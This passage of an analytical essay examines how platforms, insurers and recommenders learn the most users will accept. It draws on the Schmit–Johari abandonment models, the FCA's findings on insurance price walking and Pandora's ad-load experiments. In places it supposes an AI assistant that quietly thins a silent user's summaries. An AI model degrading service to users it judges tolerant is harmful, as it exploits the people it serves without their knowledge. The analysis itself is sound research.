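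Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, found a similar need for experience among shoppers. In an online experiment with 1,207 Americans, an algorithm offered each participant a $10 Walmart gift card for $7. It raised the price by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal, for up to four rounds. One in ten participants received the result of one randomly chosen round, so the decisions involved real money.

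A person who valued the card at $9 and bought it whenever the price was no higher than that would pay $7, $8 and $9, refuse at $10, and gain $3 in total. A person with the same value who refused twice and then bought at $5 and $6 would gain $7. Participants couldn't plan this exactly, because Porat didn't tell them which round was the last until they reached it. He could therefore compare people in the same round who had the same experience so far, some of whom expected more rounds while others knew it was the last.

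In the first round, the two groups bought equally often. In the second, after everyone had seen the price move once, 45 per cent of those in their final round bought the card, compared with about 30 per cent of those who expected to continue. Some people had evidently worked out that refusing could bring the price down, although the instructions didn't mention it.

Porat told another group that their decisions might affect later prices. They also behaved normally in the first round. In the second, only 25 per cent bought the card, about 20 percentage points below the rate for uninformed people in their final round. The gap was 11 points in the third round and disappeared in the fourth, when nobody had anything left to gain by refusing. The pattern fits the theory well, because people held back most when they had seen how prices moved and still had several purchases ahead.

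But holding back prevented some worthwhile purchases. Porat separately asked participants what the card was worth to them, using a method that rewards honest answers. In the second round, 55 per cent of the informed participants who saw a price at or below their valuation refused it, compared with 24 per cent of uninformed participants in their final round. Each extra refusal is a purchase that both sides would have wanted if it had no effect on later prices. Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, argues on theoretical grounds that forcing sellers to disclose such pricing may reduce overall welfare.

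Other participants could keep a decision off the record, which left the price unchanged. Their best strategy was to hide purchases and reveal refusals. Before the final round, a given participant was about 14 percentage points less likely to allow recording when they bought the card than when they refused it. But participants still allowed recording about four times in five overall, and many revealed purchases that they would have done better to hide.

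These results probably overstate how much ordinary shoppers hold back. Porat excluded the 24 per cent of participants who failed a test on the instructions, and these may well be the people who would have missed the connection between their decisions and the price. The price also moved by a whole dollar immediately after each decision. Porat points out that in real markets, prices change for many reasons and purchases may be far apart. The best field evidence concerns professionals. Amin and colleagues cite work by Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found that advertisers bidding for space beside search results behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

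### Listeners who train their recommender

People may also change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them, even when no price is involved. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after removing those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose songs at random, whatever the participant did, so any difference between groups had to come from what people believed about the system.

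The researchers varied two of the participants' beliefs. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the remaining third nothing about the algorithm.

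Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Those given no information fell in between. Cen and colleagues put the ratio between the first two groups at 1.9 in their summary, though these averages imply slightly less. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the system more about their tastes.

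Participants may have pressed the buttons more only because the researchers had just mentioned them. Cen and colleagues give two good replies to this objection. People who heard only about listening time gave fewer likes than those who heard nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that no instructions had mentioned. But if people used likes strategically, information about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the study found no strong sign of this. The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore better evidence of looking ahead than the 1.9 ratio.

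Participants over 35 responded to the prospect of recommendations about as much as younger ones, although they used different controls. People who often used music services responded more strongly than those who rarely did, perhaps because good recommendations were worth more to them.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because the question suggested examples, such as avoiding an advertisement for fear of seeing more like it, and because the researchers used ChatGPT to sort the answers. Across ten rounds of sorting, the share counted as yes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

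In their answers, some people described browsing privately or keeping several accounts. One avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked so that their feed wouldn't fill with similar artists. Another indicated that they liked a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Most of these people wanted the system to learn their tastes more accurately or to give less weight to a single click. Few were hiding how much they would put up with. The study shows that many users know their reactions shape what they will see, and act on that knowledge. But they might still not recognise a system that was testing what they would tolerate, and so might not know to avoid teaching it that they will accept what it gives them.

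### Who does not hold back

Even people with strong reasons to hold back may not see them. In *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond report two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers under a complicated pay scheme in which future pay rates depended on current effort. The workers responded strongly to the immediate rewards but showed only a very small ratchet effect.

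The published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025), reports that workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would. Whether workers noticed the link between present effort and future pay depended on the contract's features and on their cognitive abilities. Even slight confusion could change behaviour considerably. The extra effort made production more efficient, which gives firms a reason to keep such schemes complicated. The earlier paper raised the possibility that firms do this deliberately, to conceal the ratchet from workers.

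A trained assistant is at least as hard to understand. A warehouse worker could in principle work through the pay formula, but Daniel has no formula to read. He doesn't know which of his reactions the company records, how long it keeps them, or whether they affect the answers he gets. In Porat's experiment, people who had read that their decisions might affect prices held back only after they had seen a price move. Daniel's summaries get thinner gradually, so he doesn't get such a clear signal.

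As in the pricing example, people who care little about later offers have little reason to hold back, even if they understand the system. The same is true of someone who urgently needs a lease summarised today. It is also true of someone who would struggle without the service, since turning down an offer is a useful tactic only for people who can do without the service for a while.

These people end up worse off because of what the system learns. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, able workers who showed their ability nearly always faced the high rent afterwards, while those who hid it usually got the low one. Customers who look ahead can sometimes protect the others. In the earlier pricing example, a company that can't commit to a fixed price would lower its first price from 10 to 8 for everyone if more than about a sixth of its high-value customers looked ahead and it couldn't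 tell which ones. But this protection lasts only while the company can't tell them apart. A system that keeps a record of each person could learn who tends to refuse offers and save its better terms for them.

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, and holding back with an assistant would look different. Ruth's complaints protect her even though she isn't complaining strategically. To get the same protection, Daniel would have to object to summaries he finds acceptable, and do so for months without knowing whether it made any difference. Each objection would take up some of the time he was trying to save by using the assistant.

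## How a learning system finds the most a user will accept

Users who don't hold back are easier to learn from, because a system can take their reactions at face value. It still has to find out how much each of them will accept, and a user who faces too large a demand may leave and never return. Schmit and Johari (2018) model this problem mathematically in *Learning with Abandonment*. Their examples include a news site that decides how many emails to send each subscriber, and an electricity company that turns down customers' air conditioning at peak times. Each gains from every extra email or energy saving until the person unsubscribes or quits the scheme.

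### Why a platform may never raise its demands

In the model, each user has a fixed threshold, the level of demand above which they leave. The platform knows how thresholds vary across its users, but not any one user's threshold. In each period, it chooses a demand. If the demand is no higher than the user's threshold, the user stays and the platform earns a reward. If it is higher, the platform earns nothing and the user leaves for good, which is called abandonment. As in the pricing example, later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

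Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the platform's reward from each user who stays equals its demand. Schmit and Johari prove that the platform does better by choosing one demand and keeping to it than by starting low and asking for a little more each time the user stays. Here the best demand is 0.5. Half the users leave at once, the other half stay permanently, and the platform earns an average of 0.25 per original user in every period.

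The platform learns only whether a user is still there, so any policy amounts to a list of demands that runs until the user leaves. If the demand in a given period is x, only users with thresholds of at least x can still be there afterward, and they make up at most a share 1 − x of the original users. The platform therefore earns at most x(1 − x) per original user in that period. This product is largest when x is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A constant demand of 0.5 earns 0.25 in every period, so no other list can earn more.

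The same argument works for other rewards and other spreads of thresholds. The best demand maximises the reward multiplied by the share of users who would accept it. Because the argument applies to each period separately, the best demand doesn't depend on how much the platform values future rewards.

If the platform starts with 100 users and raises its demand from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, it earns 9 in the first period, when 90 users accept 0.1, and then 16, 21 and 24. From the fifth period on, it earns 25 per period from the same 50 users it would have had by asking for 0.5 at the start. Raising the demand gradually therefore earns it 30 less in total.

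Gradual testing fails because the platform can find a user's actual limit only by exceeding it, and the user then leaves. Before that, a user who accepts 0.4 reveals only that their threshold is at least 0.4. In the earlier pricing example, by contrast, a customer who refused to pay 10 was still there in the next period to buy at 6.

The platform doesn't need to promise to keep its demand constant, either. After the first period, the remaining users all have thresholds between 0.5 and 1. If the platform now asked them for 0.6, one in five would leave, and it would earn an average of 0.48 per user, counting those who left, instead of 0.5. Tirole (2016), in *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop*, studies relationships like this, in which only the most motivated people remain over time. He gives conditions under which a party would later freely choose the same plan it would have committed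 to in advance.

If the demand stays constant, users who look ahead gain nothing by holding back, as with the fixed price in the pricing example. The best demand here follows the same formula as the best constant price for a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer, which is given in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018). A seller may also keep the price constant without having promised to. In Board and Pycia (2014), *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, the buyer can leave at any time for another option, and the seller charges the ordinary monopoly price in every period. But *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) adds a very small chance that either side is stubbornly committed to some price, and the seller then chooses a much lower price, although the buyer still either accepts it or leaves immediately.

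A constant demand can still be harsh. In the example, it drives away half the users and pushes those with thresholds just above 0.5 almost to their limit. The most tolerant users fare best. Someone with a threshold of 0.9 faces a demand of only 0.5, because the platform can't distinguish them from someone who would leave at 0.51.

### When a user's patience varies

Real people's patience varies from day to day. Schmit and Johari first consider the extreme case, in which each user's threshold is drawn afresh in every period. Staying then reveals nothing about a user's future patience, so the best demand is again constant. But it is lower, because any user might leave in any period, even one who accepted the same demand in the period before. If each period matters 10 per cent less than the one before, the best demand in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.24.

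In cases between these extremes, part of a user's threshold is lasting and part varies by chance. The best policy then generally raises demands over time, because the lasting part is probably high for a user who has stayed through many periods.

For example, suppose 30 of every 100 users always accept demands up to 0.7. The other 70 usually accept up to 0.4, but in one period in five, at random, any demand at all drives them away. Each period the platform asks for 0.4 instead of 0.7, it gives up 0.3 per tolerant user but gains an average of 0.32 from each ordinary user still there. Asking for 0.4 is therefore better as long as at least 29 ordinary users remain. Their number falls from 70 to 56, 45, 36, 29 and then 23, so the platform asks for 0.4 five times and for 0.7 from the sixth period on. The last 23 ordinary users then leave. Nobody has complained, and the only information the platform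 has used about any user is whether they were still there.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a recommender that doesn't know which type of user it is serving. The session ends as soon as the user dislikes an item. Each time the user likes one, the recommender updates the probability of each type. When the types differ clearly enough, the best policy is to experiment for a limited number of rounds and then recommend the same category for the rest of the session.

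The best policy can also mean losing some users from the start. In one of their examples, half the users like one category 95 per cent of the time and the other half like it only 10 per cent of the time, while everyone likes a safer category about 80 per cent of the time. The safer category gets about 4 likes per user before the session ends. The divisive one gets about 9.5, because the users who enjoy it stay much longer. A recommender that aims to maximise the number of items users like therefore does best by showing the divisive category, even though it loses nearly half the users almost immediately.

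The constant-policy result is fairly robust to small variations in patience. By Schmit and Johari's bound, a constant demand loses at most 0.2 out of a total of about 2.5 if each threshold in the original example varies by up to 0.01 either way and each period matters 10 per cent less than the last. A constant demand also does well when chance variation is very large, because there is little to learn. Raising demands based only on whether users stay should therefore work best when patience varies noticeably from day to day but some people are reliably more patient than others.

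### Learning from complaints

Many annoyed users don't leave immediately. Someone who gets too many notifications, for example, may ignore several before turning them off. Schmit and Johari extend their model to cover this. When a demand exceeds the threshold, the platform earns nothing in that period and can tell that it has asked for too much, but the user stays with probability s. (The paper sometimes calls s the probability of abandonment, but its results make sense only if s is the probability of staying.) The user always leaves after an excessive demand if s is 0, as in the original model, and never leaves if s is 1.

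Suppose the platform can now use what it learns when a user objects. In the original example, fixed thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5 and each period matters 10 per cent less than the last, the platform's best first demand is about 0.41. A user who keeps accepting then faces 0.51, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.62, in shrinking steps. A user who accepts 0.41, objects to 0.51 and stays will face 0.41 from then on. A user who objects to 0.41 and stays will face 0.17 next, because the platform repeats the search between 0 and 0.41.

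Schmit and Johari compare this to bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly splitting the range that contains it, but the platform's search stops early. In their calculation with these values, the demands on a user with a threshold of 0.9 rise at first but level off at about 0.65, even though this user never objects.

The platform eventually stops raising its demand because it has more to lose as the demand rises. Suppose a user has accepted 0.6 and the platform considers asking for 0.61. If the user accepts, the extra 0.01 in every period is worth 0.1 in total. The user's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, so the chance that 0.61 is too much is one in 40. If it is too much, the platform loses 0.6 now and, half the time, all the later rewards too, for an average loss of 3.3. The expected gain is 0.098 and the expected loss is 0.083, so the increase is just worth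 trying. If the user has already accepted 0.7, asking for another 0.01 has an expected gain of 0.097 and an expected loss of 0.128, so the platform should stay at 0.7.

In this example, the demand on someone who accepts everything approaches 1/(2 − 0.9s). That gives 0.5 when every excessive demand drives the user away for good, 0.65 when half of them do, and 0.91 when none do. Even a platform that can't lose its users stops slightly short of the limit, because it earns no reward in a period when the user refuses.

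The first demand also depends on the risk of abandonment. Schmit and Johari find that when users are very likely to stay, the platform's first demand should be above 0.5. It can aim at the most tolerant users first and lower its demands on the others after they object. When users are likely to leave and the platform cares enough about the future, its first demand should be below 0.5, because even a user with a low threshold is worth keeping for a long time.

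In other models of departing users, the platform also becomes bolder after a good reaction. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, study video and education apps where the chance that a user leaves depends on past experience as well as on the current item. Their algorithms experiment more after the user liked the last item and less after the user disliked it. This may serve users well when the app experiments with more interesting videos, but if it experiments with longer advertisements, the same rule gives more of them to the people who put up with the last one.

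In this model, complaints protect users even though the platform gives no weight to their comfort. The platform treats a complaint as evidence that asking for more would probably earn less. This would protect Ruth, who objects, but not Daniel, who stays silent.

### Patience that runs out

In the model with complaints, a user is as likely to forgive the tenth excessive demand as the first. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2021) instead gives each user a limited patience budget. Each demand above the user's threshold uses up one unit, and the user leaves when the budget is gone. This model therefore separates how much a user will accept from how many times they will forgive being asked for more.

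The platform keeps a range for each user, from the highest demand the user is known to accept to the lowest the user is known to refuse. One of the paper's algorithms narrows this range by raising the demand in equal steps from the bottom until the user refuses, then repeating the process within the smaller range. Once the range is small enough, the platform always demands the amount at the bottom, which the user is known to accept.

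Suppose a user has a threshold of 0.7 and the algorithm divides each range into four. It tries demands of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which the user accepts, and then 0.75, which the user refuses. The second round runs from 0.5 to 0.75 in steps of 0.0625. The user accepts everything up to 0.6875 and refuses 0.75 again. After nine demands and two refusals, the algorithm has found a demand just below the user's threshold.

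The platform thus uses up users' patience as it searches for their thresholds. In simulations by Rangi and colleagues, the platform got more reward from users with larger patience budgets. The paper suggests that patient users also benefit, because they get a more personal service in which "the platform's actions would be closer to their threshold". That is a benefit if users want as many notifications as they can manage, but it is strange to call it one for advertisements or unpaid effort, where users would like to stay as far from their threshold as possible. The mathematics is the same in both cases because the platform's reward counts only what it gets from the user.

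Rangi and colleagues mention employment as another application. They write that companies usually push employees to work as hard as possible within their comfort zones, whose limits even the employees may not fully know. Crossing the limit annoys employees, and crossing it too often makes them leave. A manager who follows this algorithm would raise the workload until someone objects, the same process that left the efficient typist with the most work in the office.

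In one version of the model, users sometimes tell the platform that a demand was acceptable or excessive, but often say nothing. An excessive demand uses up patience even if the user stays quiet, so the platform has to estimate how much is left. Daniel could look content until the day he cancelled his subscription. A company that realised this would be more careful with quiet users than one that counted silence as approval.

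Searching for the most a user will accept is risky largely because the user may leave. Mohri and Muñoz Medina cite an earlier result that when an honest buyer can refuse a price without leaving, the seller's unavoidable loss grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises that loss by about a third. A system therefore risks less when it tests users who find it hard to leave, perhaps because all their files are in one place.

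### Using a cue instead of a trial

All these methods treat every user the same until that user reacts to something. Schmit and Johari, as well as Rangi and colleagues, leave the use of other information about users to future work. Using that information changes the results considerably, even in the simplest model, where any excessive demand drives the user away for good and the platform never gains by raising its demands.

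Suppose 40 per cent of users share a visible cue, such as a polite way of writing, and have thresholds spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The other 60 per cent lack the cue and have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Together, these are the same users as before, but the platform can now choose the best constant demand for each group.

For users with the cue, the best demand is 0.6. All of them accept it, and a higher demand would lose more from users who leave than it would gain from those who stay. For users without the cue, a share (0.6 − x)/0.6 accept a demand of x, so the best demand is 0.3, which half of them accept.

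| Users | Share of all users | Demand | Share who stay | Average reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring the cue | 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Users with the cue | 40% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Users without the cue | 60% | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 |

The average over all users rises from 0.25 to 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33. From the first period, the platform asks for twice as much from the tolerant users as from the others, without testing what any of them will accept.

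Many of the less tolerant users benefit. Those with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 used to leave and can now stay, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 face a smaller demand. If a user's threshold measures how much the service is worth to them, their gains exactly equal the tolerant users' losses. With other numbers, users could gain or lose overall. The change shifts the burden to people who show the cue, and the platform keeps the extra 0.08.

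An unreliable cue still helps the platform. Suppose one in five of the tolerant users lacks the cue, and one in five of the others has it by accident. The platform then does best by demanding 0.6 from people with the cue and 0.35 from people without it, which gives an average reward of 0.29. Out of every 100 users, 12 have the cue by accident, and all of them leave, including two who would have stayed if the platform had asked everyone for 0.5.

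The platform must learn what the cue means, and it may harm other users in doing so. Schmit and Johari simulate a platform that starts without knowing how thresholds vary and serves 2,000 users one after another. In the most successful strategy they tried, the platform first learns the exact thresholds of 110 users, as if it had raised its demands on each of them in tiny steps until they left, and then uses one constant demand for everyone else. This strategy lost about 37 out of a possible 500 or so, compared with 90 for a standard learning algorithm that tries a single demand on each user. A platform could run the same test separately on people with and without a cue. It would then raise its demands on a few users until they left, and use what it learned to set its demands on the rest from their first day.

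Companies already adjust their services to individuals in similar ways. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) describes how LinkedIn applied a method that learns a separate daily notification limit for each member, because a single limit suited some people badly. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a system that sorts users into six types by how they deal with notifications and sends them more readily to some types than to others. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snap uses 18 models to estimate every week how much particular kinds of advertising reduce each user's activity, for hundreds of millions of users.

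These systems may well make the services more pleasant. LinkedIn wanted to avoid overwhelming its members, and Snap can use its scores to show fewer advertisements to people who dislike them. But a company can also use such scores to find the users who mind advertisements least. Whether those users see more advertisements than before depends on whether and how the company makes up for the ones it no longer shows to others.

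### Two routes to the same demand

A system can end up demanding more of a tolerant user in two ways. In escalation, which is how the ratchet effect worked in Soviet factories, the system raises its demands on a particular person after seeing what that person accepts. In targeting, it infers from a cue that the person is probably tolerant and asks for more from the start.

Like the ratchet effect in general, escalation requires a trait that lasts. It also requires a lasting relationship and a record of how the person reacted. The system must also be able to learn something before it loses the user, either because people complain before they leave or because staying is itself a sign of patience. If users' thresholds are fixed and every demand above them makes the user leave, escalation isn't worthwhile.

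Learning the most a user will accept also works best on naive users. In the example with complaints, a person with a threshold of 0.9 who accepts everything ends up with demands of about 0.65. If the same person accepts 0.41 and then pretends that 0.51 is too much, the platform settles at 0.41. Schmit and Johari don't model such pretence, though they suggest studying users who learn about the platform while it learns about them.

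Targeting works even if the relationship is short and every excessive demand drives the user away. It requires a cue that correlates with tolerance, data from other people that show the correlation, and the freedom to treat users differently. Users can protect themselves by hiding their tolerance only if they can change the cue. A user could complain more often to avoid looking patient, but few people would think of changing how they write, and nobody can easily change their age. The system doesn't need a label for the cue either. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained identified susceptible users from the conversation alone.

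A system can use both routes. If the platform in the last example could also learn from complaints, and half of its users stayed after an excessive demand, its first demand would be about 0.62 for people with the cue and 0.25 for the others. Its demands on those who accepted everything would then rise towards 0.65 in the first group and 0.39 in the second. Most of the difference between the two groups would exist from the start.

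Escalation shows up in one person's history, so Daniel could in principle discover it by comparing this month's summary with one from last year. Detecting targeting requires comparing different people, because a new customer who writes the way Daniel does might get thin summaries from the first day and would have no better ones to compare them with.

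## Evidence from insurance prices and advertising

A regulator can compare the prices that companies charge different people, while Daniel sees no one's summaries but his own. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made this comparison for home and motor insurance between 2018 and 2020. It obtained five years of records on about 6 million policies from 24 insurers and brokers, and surveyed thousands of customers. People who accepted one price increase tended to face another, which is some of the clearest field evidence of a ratchet effect among consumers.

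### How insurers predicted who would stay

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of the study, explains how insurers set prices. They estimated the cost of a customer's likely claims, added their other costs, and chose a margin. Only one firm in the sample used the same margin for all its business. Most firms used retention models, which predict how many customers would renew at each possible price. They also kept making small price changes to see how many people still bought or renewed.

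Suppose two households each cost £150 a year to insure. The model predicts that 90 per cent of customers like the first household would renew at £200, and 85 per cent at £250. For customers like the second, it predicts 80 and 30 per cent. The insurer can expect a profit of 0.85 × £100 = £85 from the first household at £250, compared with £45 at £200. From the second, it can expect £30 at £250 and £40 at £200. It therefore charges the first household £250 and the second £200.

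The pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of information. Some, such as whether a house had a smoke detector, also helped predict claims. Others, such as where customers shopped, which web browser they used, and what time of day they bought the policy, had no obvious connection with risk. Firms could also use what they had learned from customers' own behaviour, including how long they had stayed with the firm.

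One of these signals, leaving automatic renewal switched on, closely resembles Daniel's silence. Many policies renew automatically unless the customer objects. Most firms in the sample made this the default, and most required a phone call to cancel it, even from people who had bought their policy online. A few firms used automatic renewal to predict what a customer would be willing to pay, and at least one charged higher margins as a result, so customers could face a higher price for leaving a default setting alone. Across the market, home insurance customers with automatic renewal paid more and were less likely to leave, but the FCA found neither pattern in motor insurance.

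### How the price climbed

Price walking means raising a customer's price at each renewal because that customer is unlikely to leave. Most firms in the sample did it. They attracted new customers with low prices, sometimes below cost, and recovered the loss through higher renewal prices. Many kept increasing the margin after making back the discount.

The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report Annex 3* (2020) estimates what customers with a typical level of risk paid in 2018. The last column compares ten renewals with paying the new-customer price each time.

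| Type of insurance | New customer | First renewal | Fifth renewal | Tenth renewal | Total extra after ten renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | £130 | £140 | £197 | £255 | £670 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £174 | £235 | £338 | £855 |
| Contents only | £56 | £70 | £109 | £152 | £563 |
| Motor | £285 | £324 | £353 | £376 | £676 |

The FCA states the ten-year total for buildings and contents as £1,043, but its figures reach that sum only with an eleventh renewal.

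These estimates compare different people in the same year, so they don't prove that any one person's price climbed this way. Prices could appear to rise with time because the customers who paid most were the least likely to leave. But the FCA also followed individual policies and found that margins, meaning the share of the premium left after expected claims, rose on average at each of the first five renewals and only slightly after that. When it adjusted for age and other characteristics, margins on customers who had stayed for more than ten years were about 25 percentage points higher than on new customers in motor insurance, and 32 points higher in home insurance.

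Schmit and Johari's case for a constant demand assumes that each person's threshold is fixed, which is probably wrong for insurance. People often compare several prices when they first buy a policy, but many later renew without looking elsewhere. These customers will accept a higher price at renewal than they would have at the start, so a company can gain by starting low. Patient customers also make up a growing share of those who remain. More than 90 per cent of customers who had been with their insurer for ten years renewed again.

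The FCA also tested whether insurers could identify loyal customers from the start. If they could, they should have competed for these customers with larger first-year discounts. Among people who bought buildings and contents insurance in 2014, the median first-year margin was 27 per cent for those who left at the first opportunity and 26 per cent for those who renewed at least four times. In motor insurance, the loyal customers had a lower median first-year margin, 11 per cent compared with 16. The FCA concluded that insurers generally either couldn't recognise loyal customers well enough or didn't discount enough to make up for the later increases.

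This suggests that insurers learned much of what they knew about a customer's loyalty during the relationship, but they did know something at the start. Among people who kept the same buildings or contents policy from 2014 to 2018, half of those who started in the top tenth for margins were still in the top tenth in the fifth year. If insurers had reassigned margins at random, only a tenth would have been. Insurers therefore seem to have combined targeting with escalation.

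### Who paid and how much

The FCA estimated that in 2018, 6 million policyholders paid at least 50 per cent more than the average premium for their level of risk. If they had paid the average, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. About 4 million of them had home insurance and 2 million had motor insurance.

Price walking accounts for only part of this sum. About a quarter of the home insurance customers who paid high prices, and nearly half of the motor customers, had been with their insurer for less than four years. Some of the others had received large discounts when they joined. *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), the FCA's final report, measures price walking more directly. People who had stayed for more than five years paid an average of £370 for motor insurance, while new customers with the same risk paid £285. For buildings and contents, the figures were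 £287 and £165. Long-standing customers held 10 million home and motor policies.

Insurers used part of this money, which came from people who stayed, to compete for people who might leave. The FCA estimated that insurers spent £2 billion a year on attracting business, and it found no evidence of excessive profits overall.

The FCA asked customers how much they would pay to avoid the trouble of switching, and found no link between their answers and the margins insurers earned on them. A particular dislike of switching therefore does not seem to explain why some customers paid more. The FCA did find a link between margins and customers' awareness of prices. In home insurance, margins were 6 percentage points higher on customers whose survey answers suggested that they might not know how competitive their price was. In motor insurance, the difference was only 1 point.

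About a third of customers assumed that higher prices reflected higher insurance costs. This mistake is easy to make when customers see one new price a year and storms, repairs and taxes can all affect it. Porat's shoppers could see the connection between their decisions and the price much more easily. Some insurers raised prices gradually when they thought a sudden rise would send customers elsewhere, which could make the connection even harder for insurance customers to notice.

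A customer may renew because they trust the price, without knowing it is a bad one. The retention model records the same renewal as it would for a customer who knew and accepted it. Some apparent tolerance is therefore only ignorance, and a company can preserve that ignorance by raising its demands gradually.

Older people made up a larger share of those paying high prices, mainly because they had stayed with their insurers for longer. After allowing for this, the FCA found no consistent evidence that insurers earned higher margins on older customers than on younger ones. An insurer could therefore charge older people more on average without using their age, by raising prices for customers who kept renewing.

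Customers could protect themselves by objecting, as Ruth does. About a quarter of home insurance customers and 31 per cent of motor customers tried to negotiate a lower price, and 60 per cent of those who tried succeeded. But none of the renewal letters that the FCA reviewed mentioned that customers could negotiate.

Shopping around also takes effort. The FCA estimated from its survey that people valued the time and trouble of searching and switching at an average of £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor insurance. For buildings and contents insurance, the extra cost of staying, compared with the insurer's own new-customer price, reaches £38 only at the third renewal. Even a well-informed customer might therefore reasonably accept the first two increases, which would give the insurer evidence that they could bear another. The FCA banned price walking from January 2022. *An evaluation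 of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the practice then declined.

### Why short tests miss people who leave slowly

With advertising, people give up time and put up with irritation instead of paying money. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, studied how much advertising listeners would accept on Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, the company randomly assigned listeners to nine ad loads. It interrupted their music three, four or six times an hour, and each break had one advertisement, had two, or alternated between one and two. Nearly 35 million people took part, including 18.1 million in a control group that kept the normal service. Each person stayed at the same setting throughout the 21 months.

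Pandora changed the ad load only in its mobile app, and it couldn't always find an advertiser for every slot. In practice, the group with the fewest advertisements averaged 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most averaged 5.0. By the final month, each extra advertisement per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1 per cent.

This effect took 12 to 15 months to develop. A 1 per cent increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent near the start of the experiment and by about 0.07 per cent at the end. Goli and colleagues estimate that a test lasting a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

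People may take a while to notice a small change in advertising, and the habit of listening to a particular service can fade gradually. The way listeners cut back also made the effect hard to see early. About 40 per cent of the final reduction came from people who stopped listening to Pandora altogether, 42 per cent from people who listened on fewer days, and only 18 per cent from people who listened for less time on the days they used it. A company that checked only whether listeners switched off during the extra advertisements would have missed most of the harm to its business.

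Suppose a service introduces a change that earns it 1 per cent more per hour of listening but drives people away as fast as one extra advertisement per hour did at Pandora. After a month, listening has fallen by about 0.6 per cent, so the change looks profitable. After a year or more, listening has fallen by about 2 per cent, and the service earns less than it did before the change. A one-month test would be misleading because it would count everyone who had not yet left as having accepted the change. An assistant that learns from reactions within hours, as Composer can, is even more prone to this mistake.

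Better measurement would not necessarily have protected Pandora's listeners, however. One extra advertisement per hour was an increase of about 28 per cent and reduced listening time by only about 2 per cent, so Pandora would still have played about 25 per cent more advertisements in total. If it could have sold them all at the same price, even an accurate long-run test would have shown that the heavier load was more profitable, because too few listeners left to offset the extra revenue.

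Records of ordinary use can mislead a company too. The listeners most bothered by advertisements may leave first, so those who remain look more tolerant than the original audience. Goli and colleagues also compared their experimental results with estimates from several methods that relied on differences in how many advertisements people heard in ordinary use. Some of these methods got the direction of an effect wrong, suggesting that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, whereas in the experiment it increased them.

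Pandora assigned these ad loads at random, regardless of what each listener had accepted before. The experiment therefore measures how listeners respond to more ads, but doesn't test whether a company would play more ads to those who tolerate them.

### Choosing who hears more advertisements

A second experiment at Pandora came closer to that question. In *Personalized Versioning*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang examined how the company could vary the number of advertisements from one listener to another. They used data on more than 7 million people, whom Pandora had randomly assigned to one of seven settings for about 18 months from mid-2016. Across the settings, the average number of advertisements ranged from 2.9 to 6.7 an hour. Listeners could avoid the advertisements by subscribing for $4.99 a month.

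By the end, each extra advertisement per hour had increased the number of subscribers by about 5 per cent and reduced total listening by about 1 per cent. The effect on subscriptions settled within six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. A company that increased its advertising would therefore see the full gain in subscriptions well before the full drop in listening.

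The researchers trained a model on half of the listeners, using over 120 variables from before the experiment, including listening habits, past interactions with advertisements, and census data about the areas where they lived. The model predicted how likely each person was to subscribe, and how many advertisements they would hear, at each of the seven settings. The researchers then chose a setting for each person to maximize total subscription profit while keeping the total number of advertisements the same.

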